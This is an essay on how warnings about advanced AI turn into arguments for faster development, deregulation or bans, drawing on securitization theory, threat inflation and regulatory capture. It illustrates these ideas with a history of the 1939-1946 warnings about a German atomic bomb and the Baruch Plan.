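# How warnings about dangerous AI become arguments for building it faster

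## Securitization, threat inflation and capture explained

Since 2023, company leaders, researchers and governments have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm, from automated hacking to the loss of human control over AI systems. These warnings can lead to restraint, such as compulsory tests or a treaty, but they can also become arguments for building AI faster, dropping rules that slow it down, or shutting out a foreign competitor. Political scientists have studied the same pattern in earlier arms races and in the run-up to wars, and economists have studied a related one in business regulation. Their main ideas, securitization, threat inflation and regulatory capture, help explain how warnings turn into policy.

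Suppose a company publishes a test in which its newest AI model broke into a copy of a hospital's computer network and took it over within an hour, without human help. One official proposes that every company test its models for hacking ability before selling them. Another reasons that a hostile state will soon have the same tool, and asks for public money and lighter rules so that her own country gets it first. A third wants to ban a foreign company's model, arguing that it may have the same skill and weaker safeguards. All three accept the test result and would say they take the danger seriously.

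In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes such a call and warns that humanity could lose control of the technology altogether in an AI arms race. It treats AI's coming power, which the commission took as a reason to hurry, as the reason to fear a race.

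### How an issue becomes a question of survival

For much of the Cold War, security scholars mostly studied armies and war. When others wanted to include the economy, society and the environment, traditionalists objected that a subject covering everything would be incoherent. In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) answered by defining security as a particular kind of politics that people can apply to almost any issue. They called moving an issue into that kind of politics securitization. They and their circle are known as the Copenhagen School.

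The step begins with a securitizing actor, someone with enough standing for others to listen, such as a minister, a general or a well-known scientist. The actor says that the survival of something, the referent object, is in danger. This is most often a state, but it can be an economy, a religion or the human species. The actor claims that the threat is existential, so that no other problem will matter unless people deal with this one now. The actor then demands extraordinary measures that normal politics would forbid or delay, such as secrecy, emergency spending, the suspension of a law or the use of force. The audience, meaning the people whose consent the actor needs, accepts or refuses. *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the book's description of securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

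A speech that presents an issue in this way is a securitizing move, and it becomes a successful securitization only if the audience accepts it. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, the claim must win enough support that an emergency measure would be defensible, even if the government never adopts one. For example, a general who warns parliament about a neighbouring country has securitized the issue once parliament believes him, even if the money comes a year later.

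Securitization draws on the philosophy of language, where a speech act is an utterance that does something in being said. E-International Relations, an online academic publisher, quotes the book's examples of betting, giving a promise and naming a ship. Calling something a matter of security is also a speech act, and physical danger alone, however great, does not make an issue a security issue. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's later statement that "securityness" is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". For example, road accidents kill more people than terrorism in almost every country, but governments pass emergency laws in response to terrorism.

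The 1998 book gives three conditions that help a securitizing move succeed. The speaker follows the usual plot of a security speech (a mortal threat, a point of no return, a way out), the speaker holds a position of authority, and the threat resembles things people already fear, such as tanks at a border. Stritzel (2007) found internal tensions and considerable vagueness in this account, and it is hard to say in advance how much of each condition is enough. Still, the conditions fit the hospital test well. People already fear break-ins, and the company has technical authority because nobody else knows the model as well. But the company cannot declare an emergency, and the officials who can did not run the test. The warning therefore passes through other people before it becomes policy, and they can change the referent object. For example, a minister may cite engineers' results as evidence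 of a danger to the nation when the engineers wrote about a danger to everyone.

Thierry Balzacq made the best-known objection to the speech-act view in a 2005 article, *The Three Faces of Securitization*. He argued that persuading a country, unlike making a bet, takes more than the right words passing between the right people. It also depends on what listeners already believe, on events outside the speech and on whether the speaker can adapt the message to them. He also distinguished moral support, which the public can give, from formal support, which comes from a body such as a legislature. A later review by Balzacq and colleagues (2015) opens with how George W. Bush persuaded most Americans to share his view of Saddam Hussein. The review treats the audience's agreement as what gives a threat its shared status, and it counts distinctive policies as part of securitization whether or not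 they are exceptional.

The amendment changes what to look for. Most AI policy is made through procurement budgets, chip subsidies and export licences, so an observer who expects emergency decrees will miss it. There are also several audiences rather than one, and a claim may convince a defence committee without convincing voters.

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Olaf Corry objects that threats and risks are different kinds of danger. Some writers had suggested that risk was the new security, with exceptional measures made permanent against harms that were only possible. In Corry's distinction, which Gaan also restates, a threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army about to attack, while a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible. Defending against a threat means, if possible, defeating whoever poses it, whereas a risk calls for long-term precaution. Much of that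 precaution applies to oneself, since one's own habits and industries are among the conditions.

Compulsory testing of every model, including domestic ones, is risk politics in Corry's sense. The race and the ban treat the hacking result as a threat from abroad. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped the vocabulary of official texts and found that European Union law on AI is mostly risk politics, built on graded categories of risk and on certification. Corry's distinction is also a reason to use the word "securitization" carefully, because a government can act firmly on a warning without securitizing anything.

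The remedy for a danger can also be presented as the threat. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, describe how some speakers in climate politics present measures against climate change, rather than climate change itself, as the existential threat, because the measures endanger a way of life that runs on fossil fuels. The AI version presents safety rules as the danger, since a country that slows itself down may lose to one that does not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". This argument still relies on the original warning, because the more powerful AI will be, the worse it is to come second.

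### When the thing to protect is humanity

Most securitizations happen between states or groups of similar size. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver 2009) explains that such groups can easily cast each other as threats, and that each has its own audience to address. The article adds the term macrosecuritization for a securitization whose referent object is larger than a nation, such as humanity, "the free world" or "the socialist camp". The Cold War was a pair of opposing macrosecuritizations, with dozens of local conflicts subsumed under them. A speaker can therefore seem to speak for everyone while describing one side of a rivalry.

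People have tried to make all of humankind the referent object, first over nuclear annihilation and later over the environment. Buzan and Wæver judged that this level "has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", in a passage quoted in Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*. Lewis-Jones attributes this partly to the lack of any authority above states. No officeholder can declare an emergency for the species or enforce the measures.

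Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, built a theory around this difficulty. In his University of Toronto dissertation, he asked why states so often fail to act against dangers that could end civilization. He defended it in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), though scholars usually cite it as a 2023 work. According to the abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the lack of a world government means that a threat to humanity gets an adequate response only if the great powers agree on one. Two narratives compete for their leaders' attention. In "humanity securitization", the threat is the technology or environmental change itself, and every state is exposed to it. In "national securitization", the threat is another state, which may get the technology first. When the second narrative wins, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an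 existential threat", and states respond with the usual tools of rivalry. Sears called the result macrosecuritization failure.

In his theory, three variables, rather than eloquence, decide which narrative wins: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the power and interest of the domestic actors who promote each narrative, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat. A rising rival, a strong military lobby and a suspicious president would each make the national narrative more likely to win.

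Sears tested this in three long case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014). He surveyed other episodes more briefly. According to Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023), the great powers came to treat nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter (the collapse of harvests under the smoke of a nuclear war) as existential threats that called for extraordinary action. They did the same, at least partly, for the damage that industrial chemicals did to the ozone layer. They did not do so in the cases of international control of atomic energy, climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss or AI.

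Sears counts a case as a failure when an actor with a reasonable claim to be heard frames an issue as a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way to survive it, but states respond too weakly to reduce or neutralize the danger. Success therefore requires both that the great powers accept the framing and that they do enough in response, and one can happen without the other. Belfield, who admired the work, asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes when the Soviet Union cheated on it and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thought the great powers' agreement to control anti-ballistic missiles deserved to be included.

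The bundling also creates a logical problem. If "failure" includes an inadequate response, and one assumes that an adequate response means mutual restraint, then the finding that national framing leads to failure is partly true by definition. Causation is also uncertain, because states that are already bitter rivals will tend both to talk in national terms and to refuse to cooperate. The talk may be a symptom of the rivalry, a possibility that Sears's first variable, the distribution of power, allows for. About ten cases are too few for any statistical method to settle the question. The cases establish only that the two narratives recur, that they usually compete, and that arms control is rare where leaders mainly fear each other.

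Other scholars explain the same failures without making national rivalry the main cause. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied the atomic-energy talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992, and concluded that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats. A danger seen as permanent is a poor candidate for emergency action. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears by adding the role of timing. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, attributes the problem to the Collingridge dilemma: when a technology is new, people cannot agree on how dangerous it is, and by the time they agree, too many institutions depend on it. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major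 war rarer but far worse when it comes, so each generation enjoys the benefit and passes most of the risk to later ones. On this account, even when nobody has exaggerated or misused a danger, states can fail to remove it because keeping it is a reasonable trade for the people alive at the time.

Sears's theory also has opponents who want the national framing to win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws on the nuclear record to argue that a national security lens is the most effective way to view AI's dangers. Its plan has states deter each other from destabilizing AI projects through espionage and sabotage, track AI chips so that smugglers cannot supply rogue actors, and secure a domestic supply of chips. Only the last measure is a way of competing and the others restrain somebody, so the plan is hard to reconcile with any theory in which "national security" simply means "faster". Leopold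 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the bolder case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to lead because a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave room to slow down at the most dangerous moment and get safety right.

Aschenbrenner believes the warning, and his argument is a serious one. The argument depends on two conditions that his critics doubt. A government that has spent years describing second place as fatal must be willing to give up some of its lead for the sake of caution when the time comes, and its rival must not speed up in response.

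Naming humanity as the thing to be protected also carries risks, because someone has to speak in its name. If two or three governments took charge of a world emergency, everyone else could fare badly. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Belfield similarly worried that anyone can use the language of survival to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

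### When the threat is exaggerated

Securitization theory offers little help in judging whether a threat is real. Rita Floyd, a later theorist whom Lewis-Jones quotes, considers this a serious gap. She argues that scholars who study only how speakers construct a threat tend to ignore whether it exists, and that securitization is always the wrong choice without a real threat. Lewis-Jones applies her point to nuclear weapons, where he thinks governments confuse symbolic threats to the state with physical threats to humanity. Judging a warning therefore requires a second concept for assessing the evidence.

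The usual definition of threat inflation comes from A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), which defines it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat that goes beyond the scope and urgency a disinterested analysis would justify. An official can do this without lying, by repeating the worst estimate in good faith and leaving out the others. American alarm over a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s is a standard example of threat inflation.

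Newspapers, opposition parties and independent experts in a democracy can refute claims about foreign enemies that nobody would dare contradict in a dictatorship. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article in *International Security*, examines why open debate did not correct such claims before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Kaufmann wrote that the Bush administration made four main claims: that Saddam Hussein was almost impossible to deter, that he had worked with al-Qaeda, that he was close to having nuclear weapons, and that he had chemical and biological weapons he could use to terrible effect. Almost none of this held up. Kaufmann also found that the information needed to refute nearly all of it existed before the war, much of it outside government.

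The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows how that could be. In September 2002 senior officials said on television that Iraq had tried to buy tubes fit only for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. Newspapers reported the disagreement within weeks, but on inside pages. By early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors were back in Iraq, had told the UN Security Council that the evidence pointed to rockets, but the invasion still began in March.

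Kaufmann gave several reasons for the failure. Leaders can choose which question the public debates, and the administration chose one that favored it by tying Iraq to the attacks of September 11, 2001. It controlled the intelligence agencies, so it could release the findings that helped its case and keep the dissents secret. A president also has more credibility on foreign threats than anyone who contradicts him. The institutions that should have challenged the administration did so weakly. Much of the press deferred to official sources, many opposition politicians feared looking soft, and independent experts lacked both classified information and airtime. The shock of September 11 had also left people less inclined to ask for proof.

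During the campaign for the Iraq war, Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said that nobody wanted the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud. She was arguing that waiting for evidence was itself dangerous. That reasoning is sometimes right, because proof of some threats comes too late, and people who want to slow AI down use it as readily as people who want to speed it up. But anyone who accepts it gives up the usual way of catching a mistake, which is to wait for evidence before acting.

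Some of Kaufmann's reasons carry over to AI, with companies in the position the intelligence agencies held. A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, owns the only copy, runs the most important tests and decides what to publish. However, it lacks a president's authority, and it has competitors who may be glad to dispute its results. Outside researchers can examine a model once it is on sale, but they have much more trouble examining the models they would most like to see, those withheld as too dangerous.

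The "disinterested analysis" in the definition is a harder problem. Whether Iraq had the weapons was a question of existing fact. Many claims about AI concern future dangers on which specialists disagree widely, and the people who know most work for companies or campaign for a cause. One can still ask whether a speaker went beyond the evidence they had, but a forecast is not inflated merely because it is frightening or because the disaster has not happened yet. Industries also play down real dangers, as tobacco and oil companies did for decades by casting doubt on them, and a company that profits from AI has motives to understate the danger as well as to overstate it.

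### Who benefits from the rule

Even if a warning is accurate and the government acts on it, the measure may do more for somebody's income than for anyone's safety. The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He proposed that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit, whereas people had generally assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. The state can give a business things it cannot get by competing: subsidies, barriers against new entrants, limits on substitute products and fixed prices. In one test, Stigler tried to explain the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s by the interests of railways, which wanted trucks kept small, and of farmers, who used trucks and wanted higher limits.

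Such bargains last because a few companies each gain a lot while many consumers each lose a little. If a rule costs each of a hundred million consumers one dollar and earns ten companies ten million dollars apiece, every company has a reason to hire lobbyists, but no consumer loses enough to write a letter. Economists now speak of regulatory capture when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. In AI, the usual suspicion is that the largest companies favour licences because small rivals could not afford them. But Stigler's list also includes subsidies, and a large company can gain as much from public money and an absence of rules as from a barrier against newcomers.

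Stigler's theory left out people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation inside the US government, included them in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was sinful. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same bans because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers had the stronger financial interest in the law passing.

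The bootleggers also cared about the form of the law. They benefited from a law that stopped shops selling alcohol on Sundays, but one that actually stopped people drinking would have ruined them. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler found a similar division in American air-pollution policy in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmentalists wanted cleaner power stations, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have switched to low-sulphur coal from the West. Both could support a requirement that new power stations install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from the smoke, whatever coal they burned. Scrubbers were an expensive way to clean the air, and in some places a poor one. In such coalitions, the moral party tends to get the public credit while its commercial allies shape the details of the law.

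The Baptists may still have been right about drink, and the environmentalists about sulphur. The fact that some supporters profit from a rule is not evidence against it. If it were, it would count against every safety rule that benefits an industry, including seat-belt requirements, which benefit seat-belt makers.

Warnings about foreign AI give people the same mixed motives for favoring faster development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a 2025 submission to the US government in which Amazon wrote that American "economic and national security interests" were best served by policies that "enhance technological dynamism and open markets". Amazon sells computing power to AI developers, so it would benefit from those policies too. It may still be right about the national interest. Amazon's stake is a reason to examine the policies more closely, but readers can judge whether it is right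 only by examining the policies themselves.

A warning can also be captured, in a looser sense than Stigler's, when somebody uses it to justify measures that its author did not seek or that serve an interest more than they reduce the danger. This can happen without a regulator. If the company in the hospital example asked for compulsory testing and the government responded with a subsidy and a ban on a foreign rival, the government captured the warning, whether the company quietly approved or objected.

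### Five questions for each warning

Sincerity, accuracy and capture are separate matters, though arguments about AI often confuse them. The engineers who ran the hospital test may be honest and still have misread a test that was too easy. Their employer may have published the result mainly to advertise a powerful product, even if the result is correct. A warning that is both honest and correct can still be captured, and may be more useful to whoever captures it because it stands up to questions. Evidence that a company gained from a warning therefore does not prove that the company invented it, and the company's belief in the danger does not make the resulting policy sound.

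Motives are the hardest of these to observe, so it helps to begin with things that leave a record.

1. Was the warning accurate? There are two standards here, what people could reasonably have known at the time and what turned out to be true. A warning can pass one and fail the other.

2. What did its author ask for? Some authors set out a detailed proposal. Others describe a danger and stop, which leaves the next speaker free to supply the remedy. A request that would cost its author money or freedom is also some evidence of sincerity, though a company may accept a small cost in order to impose a larger one on a rival.

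3. What did governments do? The answer includes doing nothing, and it includes measures that officials had wanted for years and for which the warning gave them an occasion. A large distance between the request and the response is the first sign of capture.

4. Who gained? Gains can take the form of contracts, market share, votes or authority for an agency. They show where to look for an interest, and they count as evidence of capture only if the measure did little about the danger or if a plainer measure would have done more.

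5. Could outsiders check the claim? Kaufmann's Iraq study is the reason to ask this separately from the question of accuracy. Checking requires access to the evidence and the skill to read it, and in 2002 even people who had both could not get much of a hearing before the decision.

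## The warning about a German atomic bomb, 1939–1946

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany after Hitler came to power in 1933. Later that year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could break up another atom, and a lump of the right material would give off enormous energy. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

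In January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons split uranium. By March Szilard, now in New York, had found that each split released roughly two neutrons. He asked colleagues to stop publishing such results, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published in April, alerting physicists everywhere. Within days the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German military that uranium might yield an explosive far stronger than any in use, which would give the first country to have it an advantage nobody could match. Szilard had guessed that somebody in Germany would write such a letter, but he did not know about this one.

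### From a letter to an industry

Szilard drafted a warning to President Franklin Roosevelt with help from fellow Hungarian émigrés Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, called a chain reaction almost certain in the immediate future. He considered bombs "conceivable -- though much less certain", and said they might be too heavy for aircraft but that one carried by boat could destroy a whole port. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American experiments.

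Einstein asked for very little and did not propose a weapons programme. He suggested that Roosevelt choose a trusted person, perhaps without an official post, to keep government departments informed and look after the supply of uranium ore. That person could also raise money for the university experiments from private donors and borrow equipment from industrial laboratories.

The letter reached Roosevelt in October, after war had broken out in Europe. He set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, whose first grant was $6,000. For nearly two years the government moved slowly and did roughly what Einstein had asked, although popular accounts often credit the letter with starting the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

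U-235, the light isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham in Britain, calculated how much of it a bomb would need if it could be separated from the rest. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* put the amount at about a pound. That was far too low, but the true amount was still small enough for an aircraft to carry.

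Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had also thought of a uranium bomb, and considered it quite possible that nobody had. But the theory was public, and a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. They argued that no shelter would protect a city, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another. Separating the uranium would take months at best, and a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. They therefore urged Britain to start production at once, even if it intended the bomb only as a deterrent. They thought it would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use.

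The argument requires only that a German bomb be possible. Condoleezza Rice reasoned in much the same way about Iraq in 2002, but the circumstances differed. Britain was already at war with Germany. Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists and controlled uranium mines, and no inspectors could check whether it was building a bomb.

A British committee code-named MAUD checked the physics. In its July 1941 report, it raised the estimate to about 25 pounds of U-235 and thought the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee also gave a reason for building one that had nothing to do with Germany. It argued that even if the war ended first, the work would not be wasted unless every country disarmed, because no country would want to be caught without such a decisive weapon.

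The chairman of the American uranium committee locked the British papers in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at the University of Birmingham, discovered this on a visit in August 1941 and took the case to more energetic people. In October Roosevelt approved a major research effort. The US Army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge that September. The Manhattan Project grew to employ more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, about $37 billion in 2025 money. More than nine-tenths of the money went to factories and producing uranium and plutonium.

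### What Germany was doing

American officials had reasons to think they were behind Germany. HistoryNet recounts that German researchers had a head start in uranium work, and that Germany quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy water plant after Allied attacks. Heavy water was an ingredient for one kind of reactor. Houghton's dissertation on wartime intelligence describes a belief, which lasted until 1944, that the German project was well ahead of the American one.

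Germany had decided against a crash programme in 1942, though its scientists understood the problem well enough. In *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* (2016), the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that German Army Ordnance estimated that year that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of U-235, which was about right. But officials doubted that anyone could build one in time to affect the war. In June Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theoretical physicist, briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who was then willing to support little beyond reactor research. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded by the end of the year that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed.

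Some German physicists suggested after the war that they had held back on moral grounds, but Wellerstein finds no proof of this and says few historians believe it. He thinks the American decision needs more explaining than the German one. Around 1941, both countries had to guess whether a bomb was feasible within a few years, and the Germans made the more ordinary guess, that it was not. The Americans were right, but a delay of a few months would have left them with no bomb to use before the war ended.

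Wellerstein adds that the Germans did not fear an Allied bomb the way the Allies feared a German one. The historian Serhii Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that German physicists, especially Heisenberg, grew more worried about an American bomb. Both accounts can be true if the people who controlled the money never came to share the physicists' worry. In securitization theory, this would be a securitizing move that its audience did not accept.

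Groves sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how close the Germans were to a bomb. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading scientists at the university. The scientists would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientific work, concluded from papers they had left that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one "in a reasonable time".

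Einstein's warning was accurate by the standard of what anyone could know in 1939. He thought a chain reaction was near, a bomb was possible and Germany was taking an interest in uranium, and he was right about all three. He also said which claim he was least sure of. He could not have known that Germany would never come close to a bomb during the war. Wellerstein objects to popular histories in which the world narrowly escapes a Nazi bomb, partly because they make it easy to avoid the moral questions about the American one.

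It is harder to say when the Allies could have found out. Frisch and Peierls had suggested watching activity at the uranium mines, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of one Munich chemist. Peierls later went through the lecture lists of German universities and found most of the physicists teaching their usual courses. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) says that by summer 1942 Britain knew Norwegian heavy water was going to several separate laboratories, a sign that the work was still exploratory. It adds that Washington might have avoided the race if the British had shared this.

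That is doubtful. Heavy water is useful for reactors and is little guide to whether there was a hidden plant for separating U-235, the route that had worried Frisch and Peierls. Still, from 1942 on, the evidence for a German lead weakened while the American programme grew much larger. Groves did investigate, but nobody seems to have made the size of the programme depend on what he found. Outsiders could not press for this, because secrecy kept Congress, the newspapers and most of the project's own staff from knowing there was anything to check.

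Einstein later called his letter "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). He also said the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification, which fairly describes his position in August 1939.

### After the reason had gone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had joined to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying, which he refuted, and made him promise not to discuss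 his reasons for leaving with colleagues. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. That account may be incomplete. Rotblat didn't publish his story until 1985, and he said he had left out personal matters. Wellerstein, in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues the British also had reason to push him out. Groves distrusted foreigners who might take secrets home, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat could have had moral reasons for leaving even if the British also wanted him gone.

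Rotblat also asked the others why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether the calculations would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let somebody else decide what to do with their work. None of these answers depended on Germany. CERN Courier points out that people at the laboratory commonly knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, so the original argument about a counter-threat did not apply to Japan.

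Officials had other reasons to continue. They had spent most of the $2 billion, and James Byrnes, who ran the wartime mobilization office, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. The target had also changed, though historians disagree about when. IEER's *Always the Target* cites fragmentary evidence that senior planners were already thinking of Japanese targets in May 1943. But according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves said years later that Roosevelt had told him on December 30, 1944, that he was prepared to use the bomb on Germany. In Wellerstein's account, the bomb began as a deterrent and became a weapon to use first, so gradually that many people did not notice. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

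It is hard to say that anyone captured this warning in the early years, because the scientists who gave it were themselves pressing for faster work. By 1940 Frisch and Peierls were asking for production, and Szilard complained that the government was too slow. There is no obvious profiteer either. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium works, agreed to a fee of one dollar above its costs. The clearest gains were the army's new industry and the American government's monopoly on atomic weapons.

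The case for capture is stronger from late 1944. Groves's biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's post, says Groves became convinced at the end of November or the beginning of December that there was no German bomb, and tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working. If so, Groves was still relying on the warning when he knew it no longer applied.

### The second warning

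Some of the people who had feared a German bomb now feared an arms race. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating joint control of atomic energy before the war ended. Both refused. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, sent a memorandum to the secretary of war that September. They forecast that other countries could catch up within four years and that excessive secrecy could lead to a race with the Soviets, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

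In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the German refugee James Franck and including Szilard, stated this view most fully. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not preserve the American lead for more than a few years. It said a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, so the government should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on an uninhabited island, before observers from many nations. A panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the government kept to its plan.

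After Hiroshima, international control quickly became a respectable idea. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as their physicist, produced a detailed plan for it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would fail, because peaceful and military programmes use much of the same material and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. It proposed that a United Nations authority own every uranium mine and every dangerous plant, so that any national uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that none would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

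President Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch wanted to rewrite it. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes one major change, that violators would face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe identify others, including leaving mining to private industry and starting with a survey of Soviet resources, during which the Americans would give up nothing comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

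Baruch presented his plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a treaty banning atomic weapons first, their destruction within three months, and international supervision afterwards. His proposal also kept the veto. On December 31 the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no chance of adoption because the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council.

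The second warning was a better forecast than the first. Bush and Conant had thought another country could catch up by about 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves had thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium to build one. The two superpowers together had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959. Outsiders could also judge this warning better, at least after August 1945, when the US government published an account of the physics and scientists could argue in public. The government even adopted a version of what the scientists asked for, but one that required it to give up little.

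### American framing and Soviet refusal

Nathan Sears treated these negotiations as a case of macrosecuritization failure, in which fear of the rival displaced fear of the weapon. The American record supports him. Officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe after American troops went home, and some thought it would give them leverage in diplomacy. They worried little about an arms race they expected to win. Sears also emphasizes domestic interests, and Truman chose Baruch largely to satisfy conservatives in Congress.

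Stalin was an obstacle to agreement. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, added international inspection to their own proposal. They did so after Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving control out, so the change does not show that they wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on building a Soviet bomb. Another Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides privately that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

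Even if Truman had sincerely offered the Acheson–Lilienthal plan unaltered, Stalin would have had to let foreigners own mines and plants inside the Soviet Union. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets he considered vital to his security, and until the last stage they would have had bombs while he had none. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. On this evidence, a different American framing would not have saved the talks in 1946.

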